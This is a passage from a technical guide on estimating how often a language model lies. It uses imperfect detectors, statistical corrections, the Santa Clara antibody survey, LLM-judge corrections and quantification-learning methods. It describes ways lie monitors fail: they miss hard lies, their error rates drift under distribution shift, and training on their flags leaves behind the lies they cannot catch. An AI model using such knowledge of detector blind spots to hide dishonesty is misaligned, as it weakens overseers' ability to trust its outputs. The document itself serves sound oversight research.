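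These failures have the same cause as the strict detector's misleading interval. At a specificity of 99.6%, 23% of validation studies with 371 known negatives would find no false positives. When Cai and colleagues repeated the simulation with 3,324 known negatives, the delta method's coverage was between 94% and 97%. When lying is rare, collecting enough honest responses to see a few dozen false flags probably matters more than which of these methods is used. With fewer false flags, Lang and Reiczigel's interval is a better default than the plain delta method and just as easy to compute.

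### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, the team reported a prevalence between 2.5% and 4.2%. That would have meant 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded, and a much lower death rate among the infected than other studies had found.

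Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw counts. In the validation data, the test was negative for 399 of 401 people known to be negative and positive for 103 of 122 known to be positive. With uniform priors on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, they obtained a 95% interval for prevalence from 0% to 1.8%, so the study's evidence was compatible with almost nobody in the sample having had the virus.

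Two false positives in 401 is a rate of 0.5%, which would account for only about 17 of the 50 positive results. But a false positive rate of 1.5% would account for all 50, and a test with that rate would produce two or fewer false positives in 401 people about 6% of the time. The validation data therefore made it unlikely that all 50 positives were false, but didn't rule it out.

*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) uses the same validation counts and obtains a probability distribution for the prevalence with two peaks, one of them at zero. The delta method describes the distribution only near a single estimate, so it misses a second peak elsewhere.

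Baxter's calculation also shows how much the prior for F can matter with so few false positives. After adjusting for the make-up of the county, a uniform prior gave an estimate of 1.9%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.5%. He considered that prior too cautious, since it makes a test that wrongly flags half of all healthy people as likely as a good one. A prior centred on a false positive rate of 1% raised the estimate to 2.2% and the lower end of the interval to 0.3%. His version of the delta method gave an interval from 1.7% to 3.9%.

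The Stanford team then collected far more data on the test. Cai and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the survey, compare the estimates from the unadjusted sample before and after. For the first version they use 3 false positives in 371 known negatives, which differs slightly from Gelman and Carpenter's figures, and get an estimate of 0.85% with an exact interval from 0% to 2.06%. With 16 false positives in 3,324 known negatives, the estimate becomes 1.24% and the interval 0.68% to 1.87%. The interval no longer includes zero, even though no more residents were tested. A false positive rate of 1.5% would have produced about 50 false positives in the larger validation set, far more than the 16 the researchers found.

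The survey also shows that wrong labels in a validation set can matter a great deal. Cai and colleagues suspect that most of the supposed false positives were true positives, because some of the "known negative" samples came from people tested during the pandemic who might already have been infected. A lie detector's validation set can have the same fault. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 responses labelled honest in the running example are lies that the labellers missed, and the detector catches 4 of them. The analyst counts about 24 false flags instead of 20, and the estimated rate of lying falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

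### Validation studies that disagree

The larger Santa Clara validation set combined 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity. Adding up their counts assumes that the test had the same error rates in all of them. Cai and colleagues made this assumption for illustration and reported that methods which allow for differences gave similar results. Gelman and Carpenter reject the assumption because the specificity studies differed by more than chance could explain.

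They used a hierarchical model instead. Each study has its own sensitivity or specificity, which varies around a common average by an amount estimated from the data. The model treats the survey as one more study, with error rates from the same distribution. If the earlier studies disagree a lot, the survey's error rates could be far from the average, and the interval for the prevalence has to allow for that.

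With weak priors on how much the studies vary, the 95% interval ran from 0% to 16%. The upper limit is far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the model allowed for a sensitivity as low as 6.5%. If the test caught only 8% of past infections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of other people, a positive rate of 1.5% would mean that about 16% had been infected.

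Sensitivity hardly matters when a condition is rare, as long as the analyst knows the sensitivity to within about ten points. If the detector might be missing nine lies in ten, a low flag rate no longer shows that lying is rare, and the upper end of the interval for the lying rate becomes almost meaningless.

Gelman and Carpenter did not believe that the test's sensitivity varied that much, so they used stronger priors to limit the variation, which changed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%. Gelman had earlier published a similar analysis on his blog, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), which gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4%. The choice of priors affected the ends of the interval more than the central estimate, which barely changed.

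The table shows the intervals for the unadjusted sample.

| Method | Evidence on specificity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|
| Exact | 3 false positives in 371 | 0–2.06% |
| Bayesian, same error rates everywhere | 2 false positives in 401 | 0–1.8% |
| Exact, same error rates everywhere | 16 false positives in 3,324 | 0.68–1.87% |
| Hierarchical, weak priors | 13 studies | 0–16% |
| Hierarchical, stronger priors | 13 studies | 0.1–2.1% |

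Gelman and Carpenter defend using an interval that depends this much on the analyst's priors. They argue that every method has to assume something about how much error rates vary between studies, and that pooling the studies assumes they don't vary at all. This seems right, and it also applies to a developer who validates a lie detector on several sets of responses and reports one combined false positive rate. The combined count may be large enough to give a narrow interval even when the separate sets have false positive rates of 0.5% and 3%. In that case, the number of validation sets matters as well as the number of responses in them.

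### Correcting the verdicts of a language-model judge

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to estimate what share of answers are actually correct when a language model marks each one as correct or incorrect. It uses the Rogan–Gladen formula, with error rates measured on human-labelled examples, and Lang and Reiczigel's confidence interval. The same mathematics applies to a lie detector, with lies in place of correct answers.

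Their main addition is a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two categories. In the terms used for lie detectors, the ratio of honest responses to lies in the validation set should be roughly

m0 / m1 = (1/q − 1) × √(F / (1 − Se))

The error rates are unknown at the start, so the analyst first labels a small pilot set, for example ten lies and ten honest responses, to estimate the ratio under the square root. The analyst then allocates the remaining labels according to the rule. This works only if the analyst can find enough labelled examples of each kind, which may be difficult for lies.

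For the running example, with the true error rates, the rule splits 1,000 labels into 917 honest responses and 83 lies. With unlimited traffic, the half-width is 1.16 points, compared with 1.56 for an equal split. The rule isn't quite optimal here because it uses the flag rate in place of the rate of lying, and the flag rate is nearly three times as high. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 972 honest responses and 28 lies, but reduces the half-width only to 1.13 points. Choosing a sensible split is therefore worthwhile, but it leaves the half-width far above 0.2 points.

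Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a fairly weak judge, which had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled examples, and they ran 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. The lowest accuracy above zero was 5%, so the simulation doesn't directly test a rate of 1%.

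They also tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the votes for six models, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes to measure its error rates. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average error in the estimated win rates close to zero, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width might be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but it would be useless for a rate of lying near 1%.

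If people have to label examples anyway, they could label a random sample of the traffic and count the lies, without using a detector at all. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is better than this. They gave both methods the same number of labels, in the proportions in which the two categories naturally occur, and let the judge score unlimited traffic. For large samples, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance when

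π(1 − π) ≥ [ (1 − π) × F(1 − F) + π × Se(1 − Se) ] / (Se − F)²

The left side is the uncertainty from counting lies directly, and the right side is the uncertainty from measuring the detector's errors. Direct counting is most uncertain when about half of the responses are lies, so a detector helps most in that case.

In the running example, when 1% of responses are lies, the left side is 0.0099 and the right side is 0.0345. The corrected estimate would therefore need about three and a half times as many labels to be as precise as a direct count. With 1,000 labels, the half-width is about 0.6 points for a direct count and about 1.1 points for the corrected estimate, even with the best split. In this comparison, the detector is worth using only when about 4% to 72% of responses are lies.

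Better detectors widen that range, but slowly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction doesn't help at any prevalence unless both are above about 85%. At 95%, it helps when between 6% and 94% of responses are lies. Even at 99%, it helps only when at least 1.04% of responses are lies.

Lee and colleagues measured seven current language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat direct counting at any win rate. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The judges were assessing which answer was better, so these results don't show how accurately the same models would recognise lies.

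The comparison is somewhat unfair to detectors, because it counts all the labels against a single estimate. A developer who monitors a model every week could measure the detector's error rates once and reuse them for as long as they stay the same, whereas direct counting needs new labels each week. But any error in F would then affect every weekly estimate. If the measured F is half a point too low, every estimate will be about 0.6 points too high, and averaging a year of estimates won't reduce that error.

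## What does quantification learning add?

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only one number from the traffic, the share of responses flagged. Many methods from quantification learning, the branch of machine learning that estimates class shares, instead use the detector's score for every response. This can make the estimate more precise, though the gain is small when lying is rare. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, these methods need labelled responses.

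Researchers in this field call the plain flag rate "classify and count". Forman (2008), in *Quantifying counts and costs via classification*, considered businesses that track a count over time, such as monthly influenza cases, using classifiers inaccurate enough to bias it. His adjusted count is the same as the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) reports that practitioners used the formula as early as the 1960s.

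### Prior probability shift

All of these methods assume that lies and honest responses look the same in the validation set and the traffic, and that only the mix of the two changes. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. Let x stand for a response, including everything the detector can observe about it, V for the validation set and T for the target traffic. Prior probability shift means that

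P_V(x | lie) = P_T(x | lie) and P_V(x | honest) = P_T(x | honest),

while P_V(lie) and P_T(lie) may differ. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) defines it in the same way for any two classes. Someone who takes a labelled collection of responses and discards nine in ten of the lies at random creates exactly this kind of shift.

Methods that use only the detector's output need only a weaker version of this assumption. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) requires only that the scores of lies have the same distribution in both datasets, and likewise for honest responses. The adjusted count requires even less, only that the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Other kinds of shift can violate all three versions of the assumption, and using the scores in more elaborate ways doesn't fix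 the problem.

### An example with three score bins

Suppose a detector's scores fall into three bins. The validation set shows how lies and honest responses are each distributed across the bins, and the traffic has its own distribution across them.

| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Honest responses | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Traffic | 0.786 | 0.1824 | 0.0316 |

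In this example, 2% of the traffic is lies, and for now we treat the bin shares as exactly known. Flagging only high scores gives a sensitivity of 0.60, a false positive rate of 0.02 and a flag rate of 3.16%, so the adjusted count is (0.0316 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 2%. Flagging middle scores as well raises the sensitivity to 0.90, the false positive rate to 0.20 and the flag rate to 21.4%. The adjusted count is then (0.214 − 0.20) / 0.70, which is also 2%.

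The probabilistic adjusted count uses scores instead of flags. Suppose the developers trained the detector on equal numbers of lies and honest responses, and that its scores are calibrated, so 60% of responses with a score of 0.6 are lies. Calibration holds for a particular prevalence of lies, here 50%. A low-scoring response then gets a score of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) = 0.111, a middle one 0.625 and a high one 0.968.

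The average score over the traffic is 0.232, far above the true lie rate of 2%, because the scores are calculated as if half of all responses were lies. But the correction for a flag rate also works on this average. Lies average 0.779 and honest responses 0.221, so the estimate is (0.232 − 0.221) / (0.779 − 0.221), which comes to 2% when the averages are not rounded.

### Choosing a cut-off, or using many

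Forman proposed several rules for choosing the cut-off to keep the adjusted count stable. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021) describe and test these rules in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*. The "Max" rule maximizes the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. The "X" rule picks the cut-off where the share of lies missed equals the share of honest responses flagged, and "T50" picks the one that catches about half of the lies.

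In the three-bin example, Max and X both flag middle and high scores, while T50 flags only high scores. T50's cut-off is better here because, with 100,000 responses, its estimate has a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the looser cut-off. The looser cut-off has the larger denominator, but it also flags ten times as many honest responses.

Forman's median sweep avoids choosing a single cut-off. The analyst calculates the adjusted count at many cut-offs and takes the median, leaving out any cut-off where the true and false positive rates differ by less than 0.25. If five cut-offs gave estimates of 1.4%, 1.9%, 2.1%, 2.3% and 6%, the median would be 2.1%, while the outlier would pull the mean up to 2.7%. The median reduces the effect of errors at a few cut-offs, but it helps little if the validation set happens to contain too many high-scoring honest responses,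 since that raises the measured false positive rate at most cut-offs together.

### Matching the score distributions

Another approach finds the mixture of lies and honest responses that best reproduces the traffic's scores. If a share π of the responses are lies, the share of traffic in each bin should be π times the share of lies in that bin plus (1 − π) times the share of honest responses in that bin. The table below compares these predictions with the traffic in the example.

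| Assumed rate of lying | Low | Middle | High | Hellinger distance from the traffic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.1800 | 0.0200 | 0.026 |
| 1% | 0.793 | 0.1812 | 0.0258 | 0.012 |
| 2% | 0.786 | 0.1824 | 0.0316 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.779 | 0.1836 | 0.0374 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.765 | 0.1860 | 0.0490 | 0.032 |

The Hellinger distance measures how different two distributions are. To calculate it, we multiply the two distributions' shares in each bin, take the square root of each product, add up the roots, subtract the sum from one, and take the square root of the result. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. The HDy method chooses the rate that gives the smallest distance. Here that rate is 2%. González-Castro and colleagues introduced HDy in a paper on boar semen analysis. The related DyS framework allows other distance measures and numbers of bins.

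Each bin in this example also gives the answer by itself. The low bin gives (0.786 − 0.80) / (0.10 − 0.80) = 2%, and the middle and high bins give the same figure. In real data, the bins disagree somewhat by chance, and the distance measure determines how much weight each one gets.

If the bins' estimates disagree widely in a large sample, the analyst also learns that something other than the rate of lying has changed. For example, if the traffic's shares were 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03, the three bins would give estimates of 7%, 33% and 1.7%, and no mixture of the validation lies and honest responses would fit. A single flag rate can't show this unless it falls outside the range that such mixtures can produce. However, a good fit doesn't prove that only the rate of lying changed, because honest responses in the traffic might have changed in a way that looks just like a few extra lies.

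### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method in 2002 for adjusting a classifier's probabilities when the classes become more or less common. It also estimates how common they are. The method starts from a guess at the rate of lying and repeats two steps:

1. Use the current rate to calculate the probability that each response is a lie.
2. Average these probabilities over the traffic and use the average as the new rate.

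In the three-bin example, the probability that a response in a given bin is a lie is π × a / (π × a + (1 − π) × b), where a is the share of lies that fall in that bin and b is the share of honest responses that do. Starting with π at 50% gives the following sequence.

| Current rate | Low | Middle | High | New rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.111 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 23.2% |
| 23.2% | 0.036 | 0.335 | 0.901 | 11.8% |
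| 11.8% | 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.801 | 7.2% |
| 7.2% | 0.010 | 0.114 | 0.698 | 5.0% |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 2.0% | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.380 | 2.0% |

The rate stops changing at 2%, as in distribution matching. The two methods agree because each round makes the observed traffic more probable under the model, and the traffic is most probable when the predicted bin shares equal the observed ones. Convergence can be slow. Here the estimate takes 24 rounds to come within 0.01 percentage points of its final value, and an analyst who stopped after four would report 5%. The last row shows that only 38% of the high-scoring responses are lies, although the detector originally gave them a score of 0.968.

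The method usually works directly from the detector's scores, without measuring bin shares on a validation set. If the developers trained the detector on equal numbers of lies and honest responses, the method multiplies the odds implied by each score by π / (1 − π) in every round. This is correct only if the scores were already calibrated. Suppose the detector gave middle-scoring responses 0.80 instead of 0.625. The responses would stay in the same order, and any cut-off between the bins would flag the same ones, but the method would converge on 7.5% instead of 2%.

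Calibrating the scores on labelled responses fixes this, but it brings back the need for a good validation set. Methods that measure the bin shares directly don't need calibrated scores, because they use the score only to assign each response to a bin. This also applies to expectation-maximisation when it uses measured bin shares, as in the table.

### More than two kinds of response

The same reasoning works for several classes. Suppose a detector sorts responses into lies, sincere errors and correct answers, with the following rates.

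| True class | Labelled a lie | Labelled an error | Labelled correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lie | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sincere error | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correct answer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

If the traffic contains 2% lies, 8% sincere errors and 90% correct answers, the detector labels 3.1% of responses as lies, 8.8% as errors and 88.1% as correct. Each of these figures gives an equation. For the label "lie" it is

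0.031 = 0.70 × (lies) + 0.10 × (errors) + 0.01 × (correct answers)

and solving the three equations together returns the true shares. Schumacher and colleagues call this the generalised adjusted count. Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, solves an equivalent set of equations for how much more or less common each class has become. The name reflects the fact that it needs only the detector's outputs, so the detector itself can be a black box. The equations have no unique solution if, for example, the detector labels lies and sincere errors in the same proportions. This is the equivalent of a two-class detector that does no better than chance.

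Treating sincere errors as a separate class can matter even for someone who only wants the rate of lying. With the mix above, the detector wrongly labels 1.73% of honest responses as lies. Suppose sincere errors then rise to 18% of responses while lies stay at 2%. The detector now labels 4% of responses as lies. A two-class correction that uses the old false positive rate estimates the rate of lying at 3.3%, so an increase in honest mistakes looks like an increase in lying. The three-class correction still gives 2%. Igiraneza and colleagues note more generally that treating one class as positive and combining all the others can violate the assumption of prior probability shift.

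More classes also make the estimates less accurate. Schumacher and colleagues found that average errors with three to five classes were three to four times as large as those of the best two-class methods.

### How much more do scores tell than flags?

Flagging discards some information, because a response just above the cut-off counts the same as one with the highest possible score. How much this matters depends on the cut-off and on how common lying is. The next table gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, for different ways of using the three bins on 100,000 responses. The last column assumes that the analyst estimated the bin shares from 1,000 honest responses and 200 lies.

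| Method | 50% lies, bin shares known | 2% lies, bin shares known | 2% lies, bin shares estimated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag middle and high scores | 0.44 | 0.36 | 3.49 |
| Flag high scores only | 0.49 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 0.41 | 0.26 | 2.45 |
| Expectation-maximisation on the bins | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.48 |

When half of the responses are lies, flagging only high scores requires about 40% more responses than expectation-maximisation for the same precision, but only 3% more when 2% are lies. At the 2% rate, lies make up over a third of the high bin but only 3% of the middle bin and 0.3% of the low bin, so nearly all of the evidence about the rate of lying is in the high scores, which flagging already uses.

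The probabilistic adjusted count does worse than the strict flag at 2% prevalence, even though it uses the scores. It gives every middle-scoring response a weight of 0.625, so chance variation in the number of honest responses in that bin adds noise to the estimate. The weights suit a population in which half the responses are lies. Expectation-maximisation adapts them to the prevalence it estimates.

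The last column shows that the scores can't replace labels. As with the simple correction, most of the uncertainty comes from the honest validation responses. With 1,000 of them, even the best possible weighting of the three bins would leave a half-width of about 1.45 points.

### Comparisons on real data

Researchers usually compare quantification methods by taking a labelled dataset and drawing many test samples with different class shares, which creates prior probability shift by design. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that most experiments have focused on this kind of shift, so their results show how well the methods work when only the class shares change.

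*A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, describes a 2022 competition that used Amazon product reviews. In one task, competitors trained on 5,000 labelled reviews and then estimated the share of positive reviews in each of 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews. The organisers drew the true shares uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. In another task, competitors trained on 20,000 labelled reviews and estimated the shares of 28 product categories in samples of 1,000 reviews. The table shows the average errors of the organisers' own versions of the standard methods. The relative error is each error divided by the true share of the class, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero.

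| Method | Two classes, error (points) | Two classes, relative error | 28 classes, error (points) | 28 classes, relative error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classify and count | 9.2 | 108% | 1.4 | 189% |
| Average score, uncorrected | 11.7 | 139% | 1.7 | 226% |
| Adjusted count | 3.7 | 17% | 1.8 | 142% |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 3.0 | 15% | 1.6 | 131% |
| HDy | 2.8 | 15% | – | – |
| Expectation-maximisation | 2.5 | 11% | 2.0 | 118% |

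With two classes, all the corrections help a lot, and expectation-maximisation, for which the organisers calibrated the classifier, does best. The winning team, from KU Leuven, also used a calibrated version of this method and reduced the average error only to 2.4 points. A team from Leiden had an error of 3.2 points with a simplified form of *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, which replaces the median in Forman's sweep with an average over smooth curves.

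The task with 28 classes is more informative about rare classes, because the average share was only 3.6%. The organisers drew every possible combination of shares with equal probability, which implies that half of the class shares were below 2.5% and about a quarter were below 1%. Plain counting had a smaller average error in percentage points than any of the standard corrections. The corrections had smaller relative errors, a measure that gives most weight to errors on the rarest classes, but these still averaged above 100%. The organisers had tuned all the methods to minimise relative error, which may have increased their errors in percentage points.

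Telling 28 product categories apart is much harder than recognising a lie with a good detector, so these figures don't predict how well the same methods would estimate a lying rate. They show that a correction can add more random error than the bias it removes. A Dortmund team used a carefully tuned version of expectation-maximisation to reduce the error to 1.2 points, slightly lower than with plain counting.

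Schumacher and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 24 methods on 40 datasets, with more than five million runs. For two classes, they combined six training prevalences between 5% and 90% with twelve test prevalences between 0% and 90%. Classify and count missed the true share by an average of 26 percentage points and the ordinary adjusted count by 14. Median sweep and the probabilistic adjusted count both missed by about 5 points, DyS by about 6 and expectation-maximisation by about 7. (Schumacher and colleagues add up the errors for both classes, so these figures are half of theirs.)

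HDy did poorly in this comparison, with an error of 11 points. But Schumacher and colleagues describe applying it to the classifier's labels instead of binned scores, and its results are almost identical to those of the generalised adjusted count. DyS is therefore better evidence of how well matching score distributions works.

Both methods also made large errors on some datasets, which the overall averages don't show. Expectation-maximisation was off by an average of 11 points on a dataset of diamonds, where median sweep was off by less than one. Both were off by less than one point on census data. Schumacher and colleagues used logistic regression with default settings and treated its probabilities as calibrated, though they may not have been on every dataset. Median sweep failed badly on a dataset of nursery-school applications, where the classifier gave such extreme scores that rounding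 them left few useful cut-offs. The same could happen with a language-model grader that scores almost every response either 0 or 10.

*Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) helps explain why the corrections do so well in these tests. All the methods it compared had low errors when the class shares were close to those in the training data, and the errors of the adjusted methods stayed fairly stable as the shares moved away from that point. The correction is most needed when the shares differ greatly, as when a developer trains a detector on data that is 50% lies and applies it to traffic that is 1% lies.

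### Intervals and badly calibrated scores

Igiraneza and colleagues developed Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian version of the three-bin calculation. It usually divides the scores into eight bins and estimates the prevalence together with the share of each class that falls in each bin, so its intervals account for the uncertainty from a limited validation set. The team compared it with eleven other methods on simulated data, HIV antibody resistance data, product reviews and LeQua datasets, checking how precisely each method estimated prevalence and whether its intervals contained the true value. Most of the tests used prevalences spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

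Precise Quantifier generally gave the narrowest 90% intervals that still contained the true value often enough, when the classifier was good and the validation set was at least half as large as the test set. Expectation-maximisation with bootstrap intervals came second, though its central estimates were often slightly more accurate. Someone monitoring a deployed model may not meet the size condition, because the traffic may be a hundred times as large as the validation set. Precise Quantifier lost its advantage on two of the three review datasets when Igiraneza and colleagues used 1,000 test items and only 250 validation items.

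They also tested what happens when a classifier's scores are all too high but still in the right order. Bins of fixed width gave increasingly inaccurate estimates because most responses ended up in the same few bins. Estimates from bins with equal numbers of validation items were unaffected. Going from four to eight bins narrowed the intervals, but with 16 or 32 bins, the intervals in some tests contained the true value less often than they should.

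Igiraneza and colleagues found that better classifiers gave much more precise estimates, while Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning the classifier made little difference for most two-class methods. These results are compatible because the classifiers that Igiraneza and colleagues simulated ranged from barely useful to very good, whereas tuning an existing classifier may hardly improve its ability to separate the classes.

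### Which methods hold up when lying is rare?

None of these comparisons gives separate results for a two-class problem where the class of interest makes up at most a few percent of items. Only about 50 of the 5,000 samples in LeQua's two-class task would have had 1% or fewer positive reviews. Schumacher and colleagues included test prevalences of 0%, 1% and 5%, but averaged the results with those for nine higher prevalences. An average error of 2.5 points, which would be good for a share of 40%, would make an estimate of a 1% share useless. *An overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's sequel, which added a task with a different kind of shift, but that task doesn't address rarity.

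Relative error puts more weight on rare classes, and some newer methods train directly on it. *Class-Conditioned Gaussian Mixture Modeling for Imbalanced Time Series Quantification* (2026) does this for time series, but adds a small constant to the true share before dividing by it, which limits the influence of extremely rare classes. The size of the constant matters for a class like lying. With a constant of 1%, an estimate of 1% for a model that lies in 0.1% of its responses would count as an error of about 80%, although the estimate is ten times the true rate.

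For rare lying, the three-bin calculations are therefore a better guide than the rankings. They favour the adjusted count with a strict cut-off, or a method that fits binned scores and adapts to the prevalence, such as expectation-maximisation with measured bin shares. The adjusted count is simpler, and its uncertainty is easier to calculate. Fitting the bins is safer when nobody knows the best cut-off in advance, and it can reveal traffic that no mixture of the validation responses explains. The uncorrected average score is the worst choice, giving 23% in an example where the true rate is 2%.

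The bins also have to separate out the highest scores. Suppose an analyst divides a validation set in which 1% of responses are lies into eight bins of equal size. The top bin then contains 12.5% of all responses, so at least 11.6% of the honest responses fall into it, even if the detector ranks every lie above every honest response. The analyst therefore loses most of the advantage of a strict cut-off. Bins of equal size work better when the validation set has a much higher proportion of lies than the traffic does. The analyst can also split the top bin further, as long as the new top bin contains enough honest responses to estimate what share of them fall into it.

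## Why does the correction fail when the detector is moved to a new setting?

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes as often on the target traffic as it did on the validation set. This assumption often fails when the two sets of responses come from different sources, for example when researchers validate a detector on a benchmark and then run it on real conversations. The estimated rate of lying can then be badly wrong, and scanning more traffic won't fix it.

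### The size of the error

Let Se and F be the detector's true sensitivity and false positive rate in the traffic, and let Se′ and F′ be the values from the validation set. The flag rate depends on the true values:

q = Se × π + F × (1 − π)

The analyst, however, calculates (q − F′) / (Se′ − F′). Putting the first equation into this formula and subtracting π gives the error in the estimate:

estimate − π = [π × (Se − Se′) + (1 − π) × (F − F′)] / (Se′ − F′)

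The formula multiplies the change in sensitivity by the share of lies and the change in the false positive rate by the share of honest responses. Apart from random variation, it is exact for changes of any size.

In the running example, the analyst uses a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. If the true lie rate is 1% but the specificity in the traffic is really 0.975, the analyst estimates a rate of 1.6%. If the specificity is 0.99, the estimate is −0.3%. The next table compares these errors with those on a set of responses in which half are lies.

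| True sensitivity in the traffic | True false positive rate in the traffic | Estimate when 1% are lies | Estimate when 50% are lies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 2% | 1.00% | 50.0% |
| 0.80 | 2.5% | 1.63% | 50.3% |
| 0.80 | 1% | −0.27% | 49.4% |
| 0.60 | 2% | 0.74% | 37.2% |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 1.38% | 37.5% |

If the false positive rate rises by half a percentage point, the estimated share of lies barely changes when half of the responses are lies, but it increases by more than half when only 1% are. The correction could therefore work well on a balanced benchmark and still give a useless estimate on ordinary traffic, where lies may be much rarer.

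More traffic narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. Suppose the true false positive rate is 2.5% and the analyst treats 2% as known. The 95% confidence interval for the lie rate runs from about 1.49% to 1.78% with 100,000 responses, and from 1.62% to 1.65% with ten million. Extra validation labels from the old setting don't help either, because they only measure F′ more precisely.

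### Why the error rates change

A detector's false positive rate is an average over many kinds of honest response, some of which the detector flags much more often than others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of plain factual answers and 8% of honest fiction, such as dialogue written for a dishonest character. If fiction makes up 20% of the honest validation responses and plain factual answers make up the rest, the overall false positive rate is 2%.

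Now suppose fiction makes up 30% of the traffic. The false positive rate rises to 2.75%, and the estimated rate of lying is 1.95% when the true rate is 1%. If fiction makes up only 10% of the traffic, the estimate is 0.05%. Only the mix of responses has changed, since the detector's error rates on each kind of response are the same as before.

Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect, because a test's error rates depend on the range, or spectrum, of people who take it. A cancer test may look excellent in a study that compares patients with large tumours to healthy volunteers. In a clinic, some patients have small tumours that the test misses, and others have harmless conditions that resemble cancer.

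Sensitivity depends on the mix of lies in the same way. Suppose a detector catches 95% of easy lies and 35% of hard ones, and three-quarters of the validation lies are easy, so its overall sensitivity is 0.80. The correction works for a model that lies in 1% of its responses with the same mix. If hard lies then become five times as common while the rate of easy lies stays the same, the true rate doubles to 2%, but the estimate rises only to 1.4% because the sensitivity has fallen to 0.575. This could happen often, since an increase in lying may well come from one kind of lie.

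The detector's error rates also depend on the format of the responses. The claim-by-claim detector described earlier wrongly flags about 2% of honest ten-claim responses, but about 3% of honest fifteen-claim ones. If the true lying rate on the longer responses were 1% and the sensitivity stayed at 0.80, an analyst who used error rates measured on the shorter responses would estimate a lying rate of about 2.2%.

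A new version of the model can also change the error rates. If further training shifts the activations that a probe reads, the old cut-off may flag a different share of honest responses. Training can also change which lies remain. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies in 100,000 responses and the detector catches 800. The developers then use the flags to train the model, which removes 700 of the lies the detector catches and none of those it misses. The detector catches only 100 of the 300 remaining lies. The true rate has fallen by 70%, to 0.3%, but the estimate falls by 88%, to 0.125%, because the correction still assumes that the detector catches 80% of lies.

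### Experiments with product reviews

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* measured how much these changes affect the adjusted count (the Rogan–Gladen correction) and five other methods. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise positive reviews, using 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and then estimated the share of positive reviews in test samples of 500.

In one experiment, the mix of book and electronics reviews differed between training and testing. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for classifiers trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

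| Product mix | Method | 25% positive | 50% positive | 75% positive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same in training and test | Plain count | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| | Adjusted count | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | Plain count | 2.9 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| | Adjusted count | 6.9 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Trained on books, tested on electronics | Plain count | 19.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| | Adjusted count | 16.8 | 9.0 | 5.3 |

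When the training and test reviews covered the same mix of products, the adjusted count worked well at every share of positive reviews. When the products changed completely, its errors were three to twelve times as large, and the plain count was more accurate in half of the cases. Expectation-maximisation, which had the smallest errors when only the class shares changed, was off by 20 points when the researchers trained on electronics and tested on books with half of the reviews positive. Smaller changes in the products did much less damage. When the share of books differed by 50 points between training and test, the adjusted count's average error stayed below four points in all settings.

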